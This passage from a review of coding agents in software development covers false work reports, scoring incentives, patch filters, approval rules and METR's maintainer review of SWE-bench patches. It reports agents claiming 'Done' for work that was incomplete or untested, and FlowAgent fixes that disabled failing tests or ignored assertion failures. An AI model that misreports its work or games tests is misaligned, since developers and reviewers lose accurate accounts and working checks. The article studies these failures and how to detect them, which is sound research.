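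In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written to developers during real sessions and compared each claim with the record of the work. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the figure may not hold for other sessions.

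This is more than twenty times the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. A description can mention the right files, be a suitable length, and still contain a false sentence. Gong and colleagues' program also caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in the hand-labelled sample.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. In one session, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the merge request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the requested change was still missing. The agent delivered it only after the developer questioned the report. In another session, an agent started a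 plugin with a stand-in for the real program and said that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the developer tried it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 cases where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. An inaccurate report by the agent was involved in 22.6% of those cases. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems per user message fell, so agents didn't necessarily make more false reports per message. The rise was no longer statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed editor-based and command-line sessions separately.

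Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Nine of their final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. Some of the false claims were about code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had tested.

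### Whether scoring rewards bluffing

Agents can admit failure, but they often claim success instead. An influential explanation is that companies score their models in a way that rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and a blank scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

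*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that a model tuned to do well on pass-or-fail tests learns to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including SWE-bench, used pass-or-fail scoring. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

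Their remedy is to state a confidence target $\tau$ in the instructions and deduct $\tau/(1-\tau)$ points for each mistake. Answering then earns more than abstaining only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > \tau$. With a target of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and with a target of 90% it costs nine.

Under such a rule with a 50% target, submitting 28 correct and 72 wrong patches on SWE-bench Pro would score −44 points, while submitting nothing would score zero. But a model that predicts that 77% of its patches will pass would still submit them all. The penalty can improve the model's decisions only if training on it also makes its predictions more accurate.

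Experiments outside coding suggest that changing the rewards used in training changes a model's behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B with full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. On one set of factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

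If a model gets full credit for abstaining, it could earn the maximum score by never answering, and a coding agent trained that way might decline every issue. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different amounts of credit and found that moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems but no tasks in code repositories.

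These results support the claim that scoring affects whether a model answers or abstains, but they are weaker evidence about why an agent that submits a patch also describes it as a success. SWE-bench grades only the patch, so an agent that wrote "I have not tested this with two accounts" would get the same score as one that wrote "Login is fixed" for the same patch. Pass-or-fail tests therefore penalize an agent for withholding its patch but not for describing it candidly.

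A reward can explain false reports only if it depends on the report's text, as with ratings from people or language models that prefer a confident ending. Advani's judges had that preference, but there is no evidence that companies trained their agents with such judges. Tang and colleagues suggest rewards that favour completion as a possible explanation, which Yang and colleagues say still needs testing.

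Bluffing for points also can't easily explain why the agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues overestimated their chances of success, because the prompt asked for a probability and they gained nothing by giving a high one. Past training may have made the models optimistic, or they may be poor at judging code. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Estimates from outside the agent

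If an agent's own opinion is a poor guide, other traces of its work may be better. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, had a small model read an agent's output and measure how unexpected each word or symbol was. The surprise at token $y_t$, given the task $x$ and everything written before it, is

$$s_t = -\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the small model assigns. They summarised these values separately for the agent's reasoning and its actions, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the next piece of code would run without an error.

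On SWE-bench Verified, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence. A method that used the agent's internal probabilities reached 0.82, but companies often don't expose these. Grotov and Malykh then blocked actions that looked likely to fail and made the agent plan again. The share of failed actions dropped from 21% to 15% and token use fell by 14%, but the resolve rate fell from 49% to 44%. The filter blocked some code that would have worked, and a new plan didn't always help. A score for whether code runs also doesn't measure whether the patch is right, since the shop's faulty patch ran without errors.

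Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks the report instead. It uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim, look for evidence in the trajectory and decide whether the evidence covers the claim. The detector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 59.7% when it was simply asked to find them. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The detector flagged this claim, which the model had missed when given the simple request.

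Such a detector would help a reviewer catch false claims, but it would probably find nothing wrong with the shop's merge request. The patch contains the regression test that the description mentions, and the log shows that the tests passed. The description makes no claim about customers whose addresses differ only after the plus sign, so the detector would have nothing to check about them.

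## Filters and approval steps before a change reaches review

Nothing stopped the web shop's patch before it reached the reviewer. A team can stop a wrong patch at five earlier points: when it chooses the issue, when a program predicts whether an attempt will succeed, when someone reads the agent's plan, when a program checks the finished patch, and while the merge request is still a draft. Each step uses different information, so each can catch different mistakes.

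### Choosing which tasks the agent gets

The filters that use the fewest resources run before the agent starts. They can exclude tasks unsuitable for the agent, but they can't detect a misreading of the issue, because there is no patch yet.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google has run since October 2025 on an internal version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It works on failing tests rather than tracker issues. When a developer's unmerged change breaks a test, FlowAgent looks for a fix and shows it next to the failure. Fixed rules first exclude changes that don't compile, tests that were already failing or fail at random, changes made by automated tools, and changes with more than 100 files or 1,000 lines.

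| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% |
| It found a fix | 421,818 | 54% |
| It posted the fix before the developer moved on | 295,508 | 70% |
| The developer previewed the fix | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied about 10% of the posted fixes, but this is weak evidence of their quality because most of the fixes were never opened and some developers had already started their own repair. In a separate evaluation of 195 test failures, three experienced developers judged FlowAgent's fix correct in 67% of cases.

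*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Meta for tests that fail after a change is merged into the main code. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 were about tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed at random. Meta responded by running the test to confirm the failure before the agent starts, and by holding back the agent's patch if an engineer has already attached one.

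These rules work because a failing test gives a program something definite to check. An issue like Ana's is just text, so a filter has to interpret it.

### Declining an issue

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano et al., 2025) tested such a filter on 174 bugs reported by people at Google. A repair agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt counted as a success if its patch passed a test the agent had not seen. The average success rate was 11%.

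The filter used a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received only each bug's title and description. It filtered out every bug with an estimated chance of success below 50%. Its prompt listed five criteria, including whether the report identified the faulty code and whether it contained all the necessary information.

The filter kept 39 bugs, and the success rate on these was 21%. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the paper's figures imply that the filter rejected about 30 of those 47.

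The reports it accepted were longer, averaging 1,239 characters compared with 772 for the others, and named more items in the code. So this kind of filter can catch an issue with too little detail, but it will probably miss one that seems clear but has two meanings. Ana's issue describes a definite problem and gives an example, which would satisfy several criteria.

Later checks can't supply information that a vague issue leaves out. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 SWE-bench tasks in which 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as an exact name or string.

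The agent itself can also decline to propose a change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, introduces FixedBench, 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that test whether agents leave the code alone when the issue is already fixed. One of its prompts tells the agent to reproduce the issue first, then either fix it or abstain. Recognising that a bug is already fixed should be easier than recognising a vague issue, because the agent can check by running the code. Cambronero and colleagues also point to BouncerBench, a benchmark by Mathews and Nagappan that covers both rejecting underspecified tasks and withholding patches that are unlikely to be correct.

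### Approving a plan, then the code

Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, built HULA, a system in which an engineer approves each step (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, 2024). The engineer picks an issue, and a planning model lists the files to change and describes the change to each. The engineer can edit this plan or ask for a new one. Once the engineer approves the plan, a coding model writes the patch and revises it using feedback from compilers and other code checkers. The engineer then reviews the code, asks for changes if necessary, and opens a merge request for colleagues to review.

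By reading its plan, a developer can sometimes see that the agent is about to edit the wrong place or make the wrong kind of fix. If the shop's agent had proposed to "delete everything between the plus sign and the @ before comparing addresses", a developer would probably have objected. But a plan to "handle plus signs in the login function" would have sounded fine, even if it led to the same patch. Reviewing a plan also can't catch coding mistakes, because the code hasn't been written yet.

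Atlassian recorded two months of use in 2024, with GPT-4 as the model:

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a merge request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

About 8% of the issues ended in a merged change. By far the largest loss came after engineers saw the code, when they abandoned 281 of 376 patches. The study counted everyone who didn't continue as dropping out, so some engineers may have lost interest or run out of time. Still, engineers who approved a plan did not necessarily want the resulting code.

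In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue, although engineers had approved 82% of the plans. Engineers could correct a plan before approving it, which explains some of the gap. They may also have approved doubtful plans to see the code, because they didn't have to commit to the change until later. Users often complained that it was hard to return to an earlier stage, for instance to change the plan after seeing the code.

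Plan approval also gives engineers a chance to add what the issue leaves out. The median Atlassian issue was 75 tokens long, compared with 295 in SWE-bench Verified, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that Atlassian teams settle many details in meetings and chats. Without human help, HULA identified 30% of the files that needed changes for Atlassian's issues and 86% for SWE-bench's. Atlassian's code also involved more programming languages, so short issues explain only part of the difference.

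HULA remained a small part of Atlassian's work. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that about 900 of the system's merge requests were merged, while the company's engineers had submitted more than 950,000 in one year.

Approving every step takes time. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes a design that also works inside a team's existing tools but requires human decisions only at a few points where a mistake would have serious consequences.

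### What a filter does to 100 patches

The second half of Google's policy checks finished patches. It builds the software and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files, then drops any attempt whose last test run failed. Next, a model reads the bug report and the original versions of the files the agent edited, and writes a "fix specification", a list of what a correct fix should do. In a second call, a model compares the patch with this list and judges whether the bug is fixed.

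Of the patches that passed the builds and tests, 19% were correct. The model's check removed 58% of the wrong patches, but also 24% of the correct ones. Out of 100 such patches, 19 would be correct and 81 wrong. The check would remove about 5 of the correct patches and 47 of the wrong ones, leaving reviewers with about 48, of which 14 would be correct.

In the earlier notation, 19% of patches are correct ($c$), and the filter passes 76% of the correct ones ($t$) and 42% of the wrong ones ($f$). The share of correct patches among those that reviewers see is

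$$Q = \frac{ct}{ct + (1-c)f} = \frac{0.19 \times 0.76}{0.19 \times 0.76 + 0.81 \times 0.42} \approx 0.30$$

The same relation is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by $t/f$, which is about 1.8 here. For 90% of the patches reviewers see to be correct, $t/f$ would have to be about 38.

Meta's filter, which asks a model whether an engineer would find the patch acceptable, was weaker. Engineers had labelled 244 patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. The model rejected 72 of the unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones, which raised the acceptable share from 23% to 29%. Its $t/f$ was about 1.3. Maddila and colleagues emphasise that 87% of the rejections were correct, but random rejections would have been correct 77% of the time.

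In production, a patch at Meta also had to fix the failing test and pass CI. Between February and April 2025, the system published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, about a quarter of those published.

Google's check gives each accepted patch a confidence score, so it can also be made stricter. The table combines this check with the earlier filter on bug reports. The last two columns apply the paper's success rates to one attempt per remaining bug.

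| Filters | Bugs left | Success rate | Correct patches | Wrong or missing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 | 154 |
| Bug reports only | 39 | 21% | 8 | 31 |
| Plus the yes-or-no check | 33 | 29% | 10 | 23 |
| Plus a score in the top 25% | 25 | 35% | 9 | 16 |
| Plus a score in the top 10% | 12 | 53% | 6 | 6 |

Adding the patch check slightly increases the number of correct patches. Each bug had up to 20 patches, and removing wrong ones makes the patch a reviewer sees more likely to be correct.

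The strictest setting saves reviewers a lot of work, but its 53% success rate is based on only 12 bugs. With the patch check at this setting, reviewers would see only 16% of correct patches, averaged over bugs. That might be acceptable to a team whose reviewers have plenty of other work, but probably not to one that wants to fix as many bugs as possible.

The check was more useful for crashes caused by missing values, which are reported automatically with a stack trace. At its strictest setting, it raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. It did not help with data races, in which parts of a program interfere with each other's data. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a patch may stop the interference by adding a lock but still be unacceptable, for example because the lock covers too much code.

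A check based only on tests has a more basic weakness when the agent's task is to make a test pass. Some of FlowAgent's fixes disabled the failing test, and one wrapped the test's assertion in a block that ignored the failure. Others undid the developer's own change. Google's filters let these fixes through, even though the agent had been instructed not to make some of them. Ziftci and colleagues say they are adding a step to detect such fixes. Meta added a check for patches that closely resemble a reversal of the original change. These checks can stop known ways of evading a test, but they don't show whether a genuine fix is the one somebody wanted.

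### When the checker makes the same mistake

One bug report at Google was about a payment form that showed unnecessary decimals when a customer used reward points. The developers changed the format only for those payments. The agent changed a fixed setting, so amounts elsewhere also lost their decimals. The fix specification didn't limit the change to payments with points, and the patch met all its requirements, so the checking model accepted it.

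In another case, an internal website had to link to a different page for certain test runs. The agent identified those runs by the field `archive_file`, which it found in the existing tests, but the right field was `ts_version`. The patch still matched the fix specification, which also named `archive_file`. The model that wrote the specification had not been shown the patch, but it was missing the same fact as the agent and made the same guess.

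The confidence scores didn't help either. These two wrong patches scored 0.63 and 0.60, and a correct patch in the paper's examples scored 0.65.

The odds formula shows why a shared misreading matters. Suppose a team adds a second filter with the same $t$ and $f$ as Google's. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, the two together raise the share of correct patches from 19% to 43%. If it makes exactly the same errors, then however confident both filters are, the share stays at the 30% reached with the first filter alone.

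There is some evidence that a check works better when it is more separate from the agent. Cambronero and colleagues tested a version of the check that read the agent's full trajectory instead of a fix specification. It accepted 93% of the wrong patches, while the version that read the specification accepted 42%. (The paper's text gives 64% and 28%, perhaps because those figures include patches that the builds and tests had already removed.) The trajectory contains the agent's arguments for its patch, and reading them may make the checker more likely to accept it.

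Only one of the two versions had a list of requirements, though, so they differed in more than independence. On a set of memory errors and similar faults, the version that read the trajectory did slightly better at the strictest setting, where 65% of its accepted patches were correct, compared with 62% for the other version. The result is still consistent with the earlier finding that models write better tests in a fresh conversation than after writing the code.

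A fresh conversation removes the agent's arguments but doesn't add knowledge of what the project's maintainers want. The model that wrote the fix specification also saw only the files the agent had chosen to edit. In the shop's case, those files would have contained the login page and the address comparison, so the specification might well have described how to compare addresses that contain a plus sign.

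A person who knows the project can add new information. For the website links, Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a little human feedback would probably have been enough to correct either the check or the patch. Meta's engineers rejected 115 patches that the model in its filter would have let through. But the study treated the engineers' verdicts as correct, so it can't show how often the engineers were wrong.

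### Drafts and approval rules

A draft merge request lets people see a change before anyone can merge it. This gives CI and reviewers time to find problems, but draft status does not detect any itself.

CI doesn't run on Copilot's changes until a person approves it, because GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that this protects against security risks, since CI may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting for approval also delays the test results. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off this requirement, which makes failures visible sooner but increases the security risk.

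According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, a merge request from Copilot needs one from someone other than the person who asked for the change. The requester can approve it too, but that approval doesn't count toward the requirement.

This rule prevents one person from assigning an issue to an agent and approving the result alone. The second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first person overlooked, but may know less about what the issue's authors wanted. At the shop, a developer who had talked to Ana could judge the patch better than a colleague who had read only the issue. A team would benefit from both opinions, although the rule requires only the colleague's. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

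Since September 2026, one of the required approvals can come from a program. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature in which each Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change seems ready. This assessment normally doesn't count as a required approval, but a project can let Copilot submit an approval that does. GitHub cancels the approval if anyone pushes new commits.

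Before turning this on, a project should find out whether Copilot's approval also counts for merge requests that Copilot wrote. If it does, and the project requires only one approval, a patch could meet the requirement without a person reading it. The reviewing model might also interpret the issue the same way as the model that wrote the patch.

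## What maintainers reject in changes that pass the tests

Once a merge request has passed the tests and any filters, a maintainer decides whether the project wants it. The best evidence on that decision comes from *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR showed maintainers patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject good human work.

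### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR hired two maintainers of scikit-learn, one maintainer of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs on SWE-bench Verified and covered 95 of its 500 issues. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers read the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the repositories restored to their state when the issue was open. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written it, though some may have guessed from the style. They reviewed several patches for the same issue, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over time.

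The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 were evidently the failing patches that METR used as a check, because it counted all other failing patches as rejected without having them reviewed.

Two choices favoured the agents. The maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, and METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

### Adjusting for refused human patches

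Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with what their project decided years ago. To measure this, METR included 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged among the patches it gave maintainers to review. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate $M$ by this baseline:

$$M_{\text{adj}} = \frac{M}{0.68}$$

A model scores 50% if maintainers accept its patches on 34% of issues. The resolve rate $P$ needs no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests, making its baseline 100%.

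On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the resolve rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply the averages behind them:

$$P - M = 34.9 \qquad P - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

The resolve rate works out to about 58% and the acceptance rate to about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The gap between them narrows because the adjustment raises only the acceptance rate, by about ten points. Of the patches that passed the tests, maintainers rejected about 60% before adjustment and 42% after it, so "roughly half" is a fair summary of both.

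The raw figure is the better guide to what would happen if a team submitted these patches unchanged. The adjusted figure measures them against work the projects had once accepted.

The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers refuse, but not for bad ones that they accept. Maintainers of live projects accept bad patches too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, found that 9 of 30 merged fixes brought no significant gain or made the code slower. If METR's maintainers accepted 10% of the patches that weren't fit to merge, the share of test-passing patches that were fit would be about 51%, not 58%.

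The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Many refusals of human-written reference patches were over minor problems. On average, maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR repeated the comparison, counting a patch as good enough if it was at least 80% of the way there, and about 85% of the reference patches qualified. The raw gap between test results and maintainers' judgments shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from patches that needed only finishing touches.

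### The reasons for refusing

It matters that the maintainers gave reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 agents' merge requests by hand, concludes that outcomes alone aren't enough to judge an agent. METR offered three reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
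- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, ignores the project's standards, or has similar faults.

These correspond fairly well to the three layers of intent. A patch with a core failure misses what the issue states, and one that damages other code misses what the issue implies. The web shop's patch could fit either category.

Code quality is harder to classify because the category covers two kinds of complaint. A patch that bypasses the project's shared helper breaks a convention, so it misses part of what the project wanted, while a long-winded patch may do everything anyone asked and be rejected because it would be harder to maintain. The share of refusals that count as missed intent therefore depends on how many of the quality complaints were about conventions.

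Maintainers also refused changes because of basic functional errors, which accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. But errors in behaviour probably don't explain all the refusals. In an automated comparison, Wang and colleagues found that 11% of plausible patches were wrong, or about 31% if every undecided case was wrong. They studied different agents and projects, but even 31% is well below the 60% that METR's maintainers refused.

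The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more core failures among its test-passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate barely rose because many of the additional passing patches were rejected for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

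METR recorded only the main reason for each rejection. If a patch was rejected mainly because it didn't solve the issue, the figures don't show whether its style was also poor. Rejections for code quality can therefore become more common as agents get better at solving issues, even if their coding style stays the same.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time.

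| Model | Reviewed patches that had passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual horizon estimates are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks don't vary enough in length to make them precise. METR trusts only the general finding that horizons are much longer when measured by test results than by maintainers' decisions.

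### Harder tasks and the time to repair them

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) had a simple agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 larger issues from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The human patches for these issues changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and took an average of 1.3 hours to write.

The agent passed the projects' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers, who were not maintainers of these projects, then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

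| Problem | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation. Every patch had at least three of these problems. Problems other than core functionality were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, though four patches are too few to conclude much.

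METR's researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable. For the four patches that passed the tests, they estimated 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original authors needed for the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing each patch with the human one and did not time any repairs.

One patch added a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several code points counts as one. It passed all 26 tests, and the researchers judged it equivalent to the human version. But the agent did not use the library's existing function for counting such characters, added needless type checks, and left out proper tests and documentation. Fixing these problems would take an estimated 15 minutes.

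In another task, the agent had to write a function that runs given code on every element of an array. The human version returns nothing, while the agent's returns the array and skips empty slots. The issue did not settle either point and the tests did not cover them, so the reviewer could not tell which behaviour was right. A maintainer could probably have resolved this in a sentence. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with Matplotlib's canvas.

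Sometimes the information an agent needed was available. A comment on a Hypothesis issue explained that a new kind of type should work much like an existing one, and named a file for the tests. The agent's patch ignored any custom rules users had registered for the type, so it failed two tests. It also lacked adequate tests of its own.

The agent's instructions explain some of these faults. They did not mention documentation for the new code, and they asked for test scripts that would convince a reviewer, which are not necessarily the tests a project wants to keep. They did include running the project's style checks, yet 11 of the 15 patches had formatting, style-check or type errors. METR thinks project-specific prompts with good examples could reduce these faults.

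The sample is small, so even zero mergeable patches out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Both projects also have very strict standards, and an agent might do better in a project with looser ones.

### Objections to the March study, and METR's replies

The agents had one attempt at each issue, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. For this reason, METR does not present the results as a comparison between agents and people. It does not claim that the models have a fundamental limit, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. This is reasonable, especially for style rules that somebody could write down. But a patch that becomes acceptable after two rounds of comments takes more of a maintainer's time than one that is acceptable at once.

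The maintainers also worked without CI, which would not run on such old versions of the code, though METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. The maintainers may have missed faults that CI would have flagged, or been more cautious because they could not run anything. They reviewed the reference patches under the same conditions, so the adjustment should remove some of this effect.

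The age of the issues causes a similar problem. The baseline accounts for any rise in a project's standards since it merged the reference patch, but a maintainer may have recognised the patch and judged it more leniently. In that case the true baseline is below 68%, and the adjusted gap is too large.

Three projects are a small sample of SWE-bench's 12, let alone of software development as a whole. METR points out that the models resolved these 95 issues at close to their rates on the full benchmark, which suggests that the issues were typical, though the maintainers may not have been. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it isn't possible to tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

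Finally, some patches that failed the tests may have been good. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found valid ones for only one. Those patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of hard tasks in the same benchmark found many tests that reject correct patches. But if maintainers would have accepted one in ten of all failing patches, the raw gap would shrink by only about four points.

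### Whether acceptance is rising more slowly

METR also fitted trend lines to the five models. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the resolve rate, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual threshold. With only the models that led the field at their release, the difference drops to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the resolve rate. METR therefore calls this weak evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly than the resolve rate. Adjusted acceptance still rose by about 18 points a year on METR's trend lines.

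Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models have not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant as descriptions of the acceptance rates. It fitted each one to four of the five models and predicted the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The constant had the smallest average squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the line (0.0129).

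Five data points can't support that conclusion. With so few, a constant tends to score best because it has the fewest parameters to estimate, and here it beat even the step that the blog's author thought he could see. The data look flat from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a span of about seven months, and include no later models. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* also objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers considered a clear improvement.

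According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers behind the March study, thinks the gap will close quickly, even if it is tenfold, because capabilities are doubling every three to six months.

### Evidence on later models

No comparable review by maintainers seems to exist for models released after September 2025. METR (2026) said in February that AI tools were probably speeding developers up more than before, but it considered its new data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI.

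Surveys suggest that the complaints have continued. Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, reports that 64% of surveyed maintainers from large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. She describes submissions that look clean at first but lack coherence, proper tests or an understanding of the project's architecture. The survey is based on respondents' impressions rather than an examination of patches from known models.

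The closest substitute for a new review is a benchmark from Devin's maker, Cognition. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks and define what they would require before merging a solution. Tests and a language model grade the patches against these criteria. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Blockers can cover things SWE-bench doesn't check, such as whether a patch stays within its scope. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail.

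Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Minor faults also lower these scores, so the share of patches without a blocker is at least as high. The scores can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, because Cognition used different tasks and wanted them to be difficult. Fixed criteria avoid the inconsistency that METR found among reviewers, but a maintainer reading the patch might accept a solution that the criteria don't allow for. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0, so the June scores are no longer current.

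In one FrontierCode task, a strong 2026 model produced the right output but missed the purpose of the change. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed only the first line with the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream, which the function also writes to. Users see the same text, but if the project later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker for merging.

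## What happened to agents' merge requests in public repositories

Projects on GitHub have accepted or refused many thousands of agents' merge requests. They accepted a larger share than METR's maintainers, who judged patches that nobody was going to merge. But the public records often don't show why a project accepted or refused a change, or what the person who started the agent had asked for.

### How AIDev identifies agents' work

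Most of the evidence comes from the AIDev dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, built the first version by searching GitHub for traces that five agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor start their branch names with a prefix such as `codex/`, Devin submits work from its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

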